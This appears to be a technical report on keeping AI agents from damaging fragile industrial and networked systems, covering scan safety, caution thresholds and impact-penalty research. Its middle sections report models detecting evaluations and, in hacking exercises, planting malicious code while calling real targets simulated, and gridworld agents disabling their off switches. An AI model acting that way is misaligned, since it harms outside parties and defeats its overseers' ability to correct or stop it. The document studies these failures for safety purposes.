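Tenable's *ICS/SCADA Smart Scanning* explains why some industrial devices can't withstand an ordinary scan. Their processors may be weaker than a tablet's, and their protocols often depend on an unbroken stream of readings. Many run custom operating systems that few people have tested. Some include a small web server that can crash when a scan checks its encryption, causing the whole device to reboot. Neglect is another sign of fragility, since a controller may go unchecked for months or years and end up dusty and barely working.

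An agent can look up some signs of fragility, such as a device's age, model and operating system. The type of device may also help, since runZero counts serial converters among the most fragile. Records of past failures, if they exist, are probably better evidence than any of these.

Systems outside industrial plants can also be fragile. Rapid7 describes a retail chain whose checkout systems stopped processing credit card payments when a scanner contacted one port. The testers had to exclude that port from later scans. An agent that looked only for controllers and industrial protocols would have mistaken these checkouts for ordinary computers.

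### A scanner that stops when it recognizes a controller

Many plants keep a list of addresses that scanners must skip. The list fails when a controller's address changes or when somebody installs a new controller without adding it. Tenable designed its Smart Scanning feature for this situation, on networks that mix office computers with industrial devices. It works as follows:

1. The scanner pings an address to find out whether a device is using it.
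2. It checks for a few industrial protocols. Tenable started with seven, including Siemens S7, Modbus and BACnet.
3. If it finds one, it records the protocol and, where the protocol allows, asks for basic information such as the type of device.
4. It stops scanning that device and reports it, so that the user can add it to the do-not-scan list.

The feature also cuts the number of checks by 90%, leaving out those that put the greatest load on a device. The scanner sends only a few messages to a controller it recognizes, unless the user explicitly asks for a full scan of industrial devices.

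The weakness of this procedure is that the scanner can't recognize a device without sending it those few messages. The procedure starts with a ping sweep, and both of the Sandia ping sweeps caused failures. Rapid7's Beckhoff controllers stopped after a single query in an industrial protocol. The scanner also can't recognize a protocol it doesn't support, so it may treat a controller that uses one as an office computer and continue scanning. It would have done the same with the retail chain's checkouts.

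Tenable says it "cannot guarantee" that the feature won't cause problems. It tells customers to use it only after testing it in a laboratory with each type of device, and only if it doesn't conflict with warranties and service agreements. This advice is sensible, but a plant can't test a type of device it doesn't know it has, and unexpected devices are the reason for scanning this way.

runZero is more confident. It also recommends checking for fragile devices before a full scan, then adapting the scan to the model. It says that engineers who consider active scanning unsafe have no legitimate basis for their belief, and that a purpose-built scanner is "entirely safe" if it follows a few rules. This is hard to square with its own warning about fragile devices.

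An agent could improve on both procedures by first checking the traffic that the plant already records. If a device has used an industrial protocol in that traffic, the agent can add it to the list without pinging it. The list should also identify each device by more than its network address, or the agent will protect the wrong device after an address changes.

### Estimating strain from the timing of messages

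A controller under strain may take longer to complete each cycle, and a listener can sometimes detect this without sending anything. *Scanning the Cycle* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cycle times of programmable logic controllers from the messages they sent each other. The control program sends these messages, so their timing depends on the cycle.

The interval between messages is longer than one cycle, however. A PLC has to receive the reply to its last message before it sends the next, and there must be room in its outgoing queue. In a water treatment testbed with six PLCs, the cycles took about 3 to 5 milliseconds, but the average intervals between messages were 22 to 57 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues describe the interval as a sum:

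T(interval) = T(cycle) + T(processing) + T(travel) + T(queue)

Travel time is nearly constant on a given route, but time in the queue varies with the traffic sent to the PLC and how busy its processor is. If the intervals grow, the control program may be running more slowly or messages may be waiting longer, and either can be a sign of strain.

One experiment shows that a small change in the cycle can be detected from outside. The researchers added a short delay to one PLC's program without affecting its normal operation, and the average interval rose from about 41 to 45 milliseconds. An agent could record a controller's normal intervals and pause its own queries if the intervals grew. The researchers could tell the six PLCs apart with 96% accuracy from about 120 messages, or 3.6 seconds of traffic.

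But Ahmed and colleagues developed the method to detect attackers impersonating a PLC, not to measure strain. It requires a record of normal behavior, and changing the control program also changes the timing. It doesn't show how close a PLC is to its watchdog timer's limit, because the timer limits the length of the cycle, not the interval between messages. It also can't warn of a crash caused by one bad message, since the timing may be normal until that message arrives.

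### How sure an agent has to be

None of this evidence gives certainty, so an agent needs a rule for when to be careful. Suppose caution costs c, whether or not the system turns out to be fragile, and a failure costs H. Let p be the probability that the system is fragile. If the agent goes ahead without caution, the expected loss is p × H. If it is cautious, the loss is c. Caution is therefore worthwhile when p × H is greater than c, or

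p > c / H

For example, an agent at a chip plant might be able to wait to act until the current batch of wafers is finished. The delay would cost $500, and a failure would ruin $50,000 worth of wafers. The agent should wait if the chance that the system is fragile is above a threshold of $500 / $50,000, or 1%. If asking an engineer would settle the question for $50, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

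In the tests at the US national laboratories, one device in 38 (2.6%) failed, which is above the 1% threshold, and the rate in CERN's tests was much higher. An agent that knows only that a device belongs to a plant should probably be cautious by default.

Weak evidence of safety may not change this. Suppose 10% of the devices on a network are fragile, and the agent finds that one of them has a maker code it associates with office equipment. If 95% of the sturdy devices have such a code but so do 20% of the fragile ones, the probability that this device is fragile falls to

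(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%

The evidence has cut the risk by more than three quarters, and the agent should still wait.

The rule simplifies by assuming that acting on a fragile system always causes the harm and that caution always prevents it. If the action causes a failure only with probability q, the threshold becomes c / (q × H). One type of scan stopped the laboratories' protective relay on the first attempt, then had no effect in 16 more. If q is 1 in 17, the threshold in the wafer example rises from 1% to 17%.

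That higher threshold applies only to a single action. If the agent repeats the scan 20 times and each scan carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 70%, and the threshold for the whole series drops to 1.4%. An agent that only checks the threshold for each scan separately will take far more risk than it intends.

### Can language models tell a test from real use?

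Developers often test language models in simulations, and the models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Their scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found overall scores of up to 0.83.

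Some of the cues the models used were irrelevant. All the judges tended to rate records written by Claude models as more realistic than records written by others, so part of their judgment depended on writing style. Models may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of six open-weight models separated test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7.

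An agent on a live system needs an estimate of how often it will mistake real work for a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the records in every category of test, but also labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Many of these conversations came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

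That error rate matters a great deal when tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, then in every 1,000 conversations the model would correctly flag about one as a test and wrongly flag about 54. About 98% of those it flagged would be real conversations.

An agent may be more likely to mistake a live system for a test when the stakes are high. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that people probably don't use models for yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. An agent working in an actual power station might then be especially likely to doubt that the station is real.

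### Whether belief in a simulation changes an agent's care

Models may be more careful when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and suspicion didn't always help. In one pouring task, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated test, but it poured anyway because it guessed that the test probably required it to.

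A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks somebody is testing its behavior, but an excuse not to if it thinks the people and computers around it are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the most serious run in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. The model described this person as a simulated character.

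The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and asked the model whether the person was real. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that was meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. In 12%, it cited the date because it thought a date in 2026 must be artificial.

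OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar mistakes in another simulated exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes justified an attack by saying the target was simulated. It once called a file's digital fingerprint fake because it counted 63 characters instead of the 64 that were there.

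It is less clear that these beliefs caused the carelessness. The models may have been aiming to finish the task and produced justifications afterwards. Anthropic tested this using the earlier intrusion, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to this plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

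Plainer statements worked better. When a line in a tool's output stated outright that the computer was live and on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. But when Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, stating or suggesting that the person was real, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

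These rates also come from hacking exercises and don't apply to an agent doing maintenance in a plant. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in the same kind of exercise, but they also suspected more often that their behavior was being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. For Mythos 5 at least, the results suggest that an agent may correctly recognize a live system and still not treat it as one.

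### Why "probably a test" is a poor reason to act freely

The threshold for caution also applies to deciding whether a system is real or simulated. Suppose a careless action would certainly ruin $50,000 of wafers if the plant is real and do no damage if it is simulated, and waiting costs $500. The agent should skip the wait only if it is more than 99% sure that the plant is simulated. The research gives little reason to trust a model's stated 99% confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues report that even in internal use, where the work was real, OpenAI found signs at a rate of 0.76% that its models believed they were in a simulation.

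Caution does little harm in a simulation, because waiting delays no real production. If the developers are testing whether the agent is careful, an agent that acts carelessly rightly fails the test. If they are testing something else, they can tell the agent which systems are simulated and what it may do to them.

An agent can do real damage even when it correctly believes it is in a test. The models in Anthropic's four intrusions were in a test, as their instructions said, but they broke into computers that belonged to other organizations.

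## Penalizing impact: the formulas and the experiments

An agent that recognizes a live system also needs a reason to be careful with it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, that reason has to be part of the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why it is often missing. Suppose a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Going around the vase takes longer, and knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot knocks it over. A reward that covers only the task makes the agent indifferent to everything else, so it may do major damage for a tiny increase in reward.

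A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything that might break. The person who ordered the inventory at the chip plant probably wouldn't have thought to penalize ruining wafers. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed a general penalty for changing the environment. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, as they have in a working plant. They also noted that different tasks share many side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one penalty might work for both.

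An impact penalty usually has this form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state, and d(s, b) measures how far s deviates from b. The weight λ determines how much the deviation counts. If λ is zero, the agent considers only its task, and if λ is very large, it does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that most proposals fit this form and differ only in b, d and λ.

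A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent making an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would stop it from breaking the eggs. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the time saved by walking into a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

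### Three baselines and how they fail

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes that other people or natural processes make |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the benefit of its own task |
| Inaction at each step | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent doesn't prevent harm that an earlier action set in motion |

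The starting state is the simplest baseline, but comparing against it penalizes the agent for every change, including those it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. In a plant, an agent with this baseline might reverse an operator's new set point because the tank's level no longer matches its starting level.

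Inaction from the start solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt to break. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had warned that an agent might restore the default outcome after reaching its goal. An agent that restarts a failed cooling pump could have the same incentive to switch it off again.

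*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase later. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it later breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on.

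Even this remedy can fail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the simulation adds a penalty for the broken vase. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for letting it break and has no reason to close the door.

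In a 2019 revision of their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues had recommended inaction at each step as the baseline, but they now recommended inaction from the start. To keep the agent from undoing its task, they suggested rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They want a baseline that lets the agent close the door without letting it put the vase back on the belt, and they conclude that nobody has found one.

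Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that only takes inventory, since the plant's controllers keep running the process without it, but it would be dangerous for an agent that regulates a valve.

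### Measuring the deviation

A count of what has changed, the obvious measure of deviation, depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which could be described as constant or as constantly changing. A count also ignores whether a change matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

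Another option is to base the penalty on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases brings the same penalty as breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step would have no reason to avoid others.

**Relative reachability**, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

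d(s, b) = (1/n) × Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x. Reach(s, x) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x by the best route. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If it is below 1, Reach is lower for states that take longer to reach and zero for states the agent can never reach. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses of reachability add to the penalty.

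For example, suppose a system has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. An action that puts four of them permanently out of reach gets a penalty of 0.4, and an action that closes off only one gets 0.1. The method is difficult to apply to large systems because it compares every state with every other, and a plant with just 30 valves, each either open or closed, has more than a billion states.

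**Attainable utility preservation (AUP)**, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent never pursues these goals. It only keeps track of how well it could achieve them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here, a is the action the agent is considering, ∅ means doing nothing, and R(s, a) is the task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

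The auxiliary goals can be random because damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once. A broken machine hinders every goal that depends on it, probably including whatever the designer wanted but forgot to specify.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes gains. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would let the agent achieve more of every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. However, AUP also discourages improvements that everyone would welcome.

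These measures concern what the agent itself can still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that a side effect can be good for one agent and bad for another, so a penalty should also account for what others can do. If an agent locked the operators out of a controller but kept its own access, a penalty based on its own abilities might miss most of the harm.

**The future-task method**, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, uses a bonus in place of a penalty. The agent earns extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could do a variety of other tasks next:

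bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s. E is the expected value, and β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

On its own, this bonus would make the agent save the sushi, since some future task might need it. The researchers therefore replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b), where b is the baseline state that inaction from the start would have led to. If a task would have taken 4 steps from the baseline but takes 10 from the current state, and γ is 0.99, its contribution falls from 0.96 to 0.90. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks that need it contribute nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to interfere. When chance plays no role in the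 environment, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### A worked example with a protective relay

The only device that failed in the US laboratories' scanning tests was a protective relay. Suppose an agent has to identify such a relay. Passive listening yields most of the information and earns a reward of 0.7. A probe yields all of it and earns 1.0, but has a 10% chance of making the relay stop responding.

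The designer has chosen two auxiliary goals that depend on the relay, such as reading its measurements and changing its settings. Each is worth 1 if the relay works and 0 if it is silent. A probe lowers the expected value of each goal from 1 to 0.9, so

Penalty = |0.9 − 1| + |0.9 − 1| = 0.2

Scale = 1 + 1 = 2

Penalty / Scale = 0.1

Listening leaves both goals unchanged and has no penalty. The agent therefore earns 0.7 if it listens and 1 − 0.1λ if it probes, so it prefers to listen only if λ is greater than 3.

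This is the earlier rule for caution, p > c / H, in another form. Caution gives up c = 0.3 in reward, the probability of harm is p = 0.1, and λ takes the place of H, the loss from a failure. If the probability were the laboratories' 1 in 38, λ would have to exceed 11.4 to prevent the probe. The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. If neither involved the relay, the penalty would be zero and the agent would probe at any λ.

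A λ above 3 is high. In the small simulated worlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019, the agent never finished its task if λ exceeded 1. Finishing ended the simulation and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At λ = 3, an agent would not take any action that earned 1 but reduced its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals by more than a third, even if that reduction was part of the job. This is one reason λ is hard to choose.

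### Gridworld experiments, 2019 and 2020

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are simulated floor plans where an agent moves one square at a time. For the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 rounds in each of three gridworlds: the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt, and a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. In the last one, an agent that takes the shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. They combined each baseline with several deviation measures and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

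The failures were much as predicted. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With inaction from the start as the baseline, most versions put the vase back. Agents that only considered whether they could return to the baseline pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with inaction at each step as the baseline did well in all three worlds.

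These results are a best case. For each combination, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safety and success hidden from the agent. A plant's operators have no such measure. If they did, they could use it as the reward. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 random auxiliary goals, and removed parts of AUP to see which ones mattered:

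| Agent | Worlds passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | 5 of 5 | Nothing |
| AUP with inaction from the start | 4 of 5 | Put a rescued vase back on the belt |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | 4 of 5 | Disabled its off switch |
| AUP with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Disabled its off switch and stopped a pallet on its way to a person |
| Relative reachability | 3 of 5 | Disabled its off switch and put the vase back |
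| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch |

Relative reachability did worse than AUP mainly because this version compared the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports the idea that damage affects many goals at once. But the full AUP agent had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model disabled its off switch because it could not look far enough ahead to see the delayed effect.

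The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which the agent collects coins among boxes and can get the boxes permanently stuck. The sushi column below counts how often the agent interfered with the dish in each round, and the other columns count side effects:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
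| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can never return to the starting state, and rewarding it for being able to return is useless in the coin puzzles. The exact future-task method caused no side effects wherever it could run, but it could not handle three boxes. The neural network, which estimates the same reward, could handle three boxes but still got about one of them stuck per round. Any real computer network is far larger than this puzzle and would need a similar estimate, so the last row is a better guide to practical results than the zeros above it.

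### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die according to simple rules about their neighbors. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing unwanted red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The agent freezes the cells around it, so it can disturb a changing pattern just by coming close. This makes SafeLife the most similar of these tests to a device that fails when somebody queries it.

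The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type. To score side effects, it compares the green cells after the agent's run with the green cells in a run without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. Because this makes runs differ, the benchmark averages over 1,000 moments from each run.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from the starting state. The results for removing red patterns, where 1 is the maximum, were:

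| λ | Task completed, no spawners | Green side effects, no spawners | Task completed, with spawners | Green side effects, with spawners | Yellow side effects, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects by about 30% at λ = 1 and lowered performance only slightly. With spawners, even λ = 0.5 increased the disruption of yellow cells tenfold. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a change from the starting state, so the agents destroyed the spawners. This is the sushi problem again, in an environment that changes by itself, like every working plant.

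In another task, the agent only had to find the exit. Without a penalty, it succeeded 64% of the time. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, it succeeded 6.7% of the time and caused slightly more damage.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and making that number high became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and only then began to train on its task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained without a penalty:

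| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, no spawners, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |

AUP's advantage was greatest with spawners, where a penalty for changes from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward. Without spawners, that simpler penalty often prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. In the tests on different settings, λ rose gradually during training to a final value, usually 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

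The researchers did not expect one meaningless goal to work so well. They guess that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so AUP can detect the destruction using almost any goal. But settings with four or eight goals did worse, contrary to the gridworld results, and the researchers could not explain why. This makes it hard to predict how AUP would behave elsewhere.

In the main comparison, the agents also faced the levels they had trained on. When every level was new, agents trained with AUP still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty, though the AUP agents' scores generally got worse as the number of training levels grew. The penalty also does not prevent damage during training. An agent that must take 100,000 random steps before it learns any caution has to learn in a simulation that includes the equipment's faults.

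### Keeping options open until the objective is known

The early formulas came from intuition and examples. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) asked what problem an impact penalty solves. In their account, the agent starts work knowing which objectives are possible and how likely each one is, but not which is the true one. A person later reveals the true objective, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. They prove that the best plan maximizes the reward the agent can expect before the objective is revealed plus how well it can expect to do afterwards, averaged over the possible objectives.

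In the relay example, suppose the staff will explain what they really want right after the agent's first step. Probing now earns 0.3 more than listening. The staff's later requests will be worth 5 if the relay works and nothing if it is silent. Probing has a 10% chance of silencing the relay, an average loss of 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 gain, so the agent should listen. This calculation doesn't need λ, but somebody has to estimate the value of the later requests.

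If the chance of learning the true objective is the same at every step, p, the agent can follow a rule that looks much like an impact penalty:

reward(s) = R(s) − p / (1 − p) × E[V(b) − V(s)]

R(s) is the average reward over the possible objectives. V(s) is the most the agent could still earn from state s if it knew the true objective. V(b) is the same quantity for the baseline b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. E is the average over the possible objectives.

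The fraction p / (1 − p) takes the place of λ. It is about 0.11 if p is 10%, and 3 if p is 75%. The sooner the agent expects to learn the true objective, the more it should keep its options open, because its current guess will matter for only a short time. If nobody will ever correct the agent, it should follow its best guess. These weights are not directly comparable with the λ in the relay example, because this formula penalizes a silent relay at every step, while the example penalizes the probe only once.

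Turner and colleagues tested the idea by changing an agent's objective after ten steps in two gridworlds, using 1,000 random objectives in each. In the world with the crate, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent for 780 of the objectives. In the world with the person, it did better for only 493, about half, although its average score was slightly higher. The researchers don't know why the results differ between the two worlds.

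The researchers also tested the designer's presumed objective of reaching the goal without the side effect. AUP led by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. With the exact opposite objective, it trailed by only 2 and 20 points. This is good evidence that AUP kept its options open, but it comes only from worlds small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible score.

The theory assumes that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. A real agent might be able to avoid correction, and an agent that values its own options has a reason to avoid it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also say they have not shown that AUP or any other existing method solves their problem, so the theory supports the general approach more than any particular formula.

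### Impact penalties for language models

None of the agents in these experiments was a language model. AUP needs an estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal after each action, and nobody can calculate that exactly for an agent working on a company's computers. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, get around this by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check:

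Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. The system then picks the action for which usefulness minus λ × Δ is highest. An action that every overseer scores about the same as the default gets little penalty.

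The method also adjusts λ during the work:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 otherwise. The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that if a high enough λ makes the agent safe, the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, even in situations chosen to be as difficult as possible.

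They tested it on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records unethical choices. In both, the rate of violations closely matched the chosen target.

A guaranteed limit on how often harm occurs could be very useful for a database with good backups, but it is less suitable for a relay or an infusion pump. The method raises λ only after something has gone wrong, and lowers it again after a quiet period. It does not limit how severe each harm is, so a crashed web page and an injured person could count the same. The method also requires feedback on whether each action did harm, and an agent on a network may not be able to tell a crashed controller from an unused address.

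*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects its training of tool-using agents to the research on side effects and reversibility, but doesn't use a penalty. In its tests, agents trained on both good and bad examples of tool calls were no better at avoiding unnecessary calls than agents trained on good examples alone. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact.

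*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment, or how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plans to use the water there. But they noted that such a penalty could underrate large harms. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. The 2025 paper uses empowerment to assess agents' capabilities, but an agent with a low score could still have access to such a button.

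## Where impact penalties fall short in real systems

In the relay example, the agent knew that a probe had a 10% chance of silencing the relay, and any λ above 3 made it listen instead. Suppose the agent has never seen a relay fail when probed and puts the chance at zero. It then expects both auxiliary goals to be worth as much after a probe as before, so the penalty is zero. Probing scores 1.0 and listening scores 0.7 whatever the value of λ, so the agent probes, even though the probe still has a 10% chance of silencing the relay.

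A risk estimate slightly above zero is not much better. To prevent the probe, λ must exceed 0.3 divided by the estimated risk, so an estimate of 0.1% requires a λ above 300. At that weight, the agent would refuse any action that earned a reward of 1 but reduced its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals by more than a third of one percent.

### Indifference and ignorance

With an impact penalty, the damage an agent expects to cause counts against it. This gives the agent a reason to avoid a vase it would otherwise knowingly break, but it doesn't help if the agent doesn't know the vase is there.

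The scanning incidents look much more like ignorance. Whoever ran the inventory at the chip plant didn't want to ruin $50,000 worth of wafers and would probably have accepted a slower method. A penalty for ruined wafers would have changed nothing, because that person didn't expect to ruin any. AI agents have caused both foreseen and unforeseen harm. The agent that removed a website's certificate had recognized that this would disable secure connections, so a penalty might have stopped it. The agent that added a library without checking whether the platform could run it probably expected no damage.

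Researchers on impact penalties have mostly not addressed side effects caused by an agent's ignorance. Lindner and colleagues study only side effects that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible plan for its reward. When Turner and colleagues derived a penalty from uncertainty about the objective, they assumed that the agent could observe the complete state of its world. An agent on a network can't observe some parts of that state, such as a fault in a relay's firmware.

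### Predicting harm before acting

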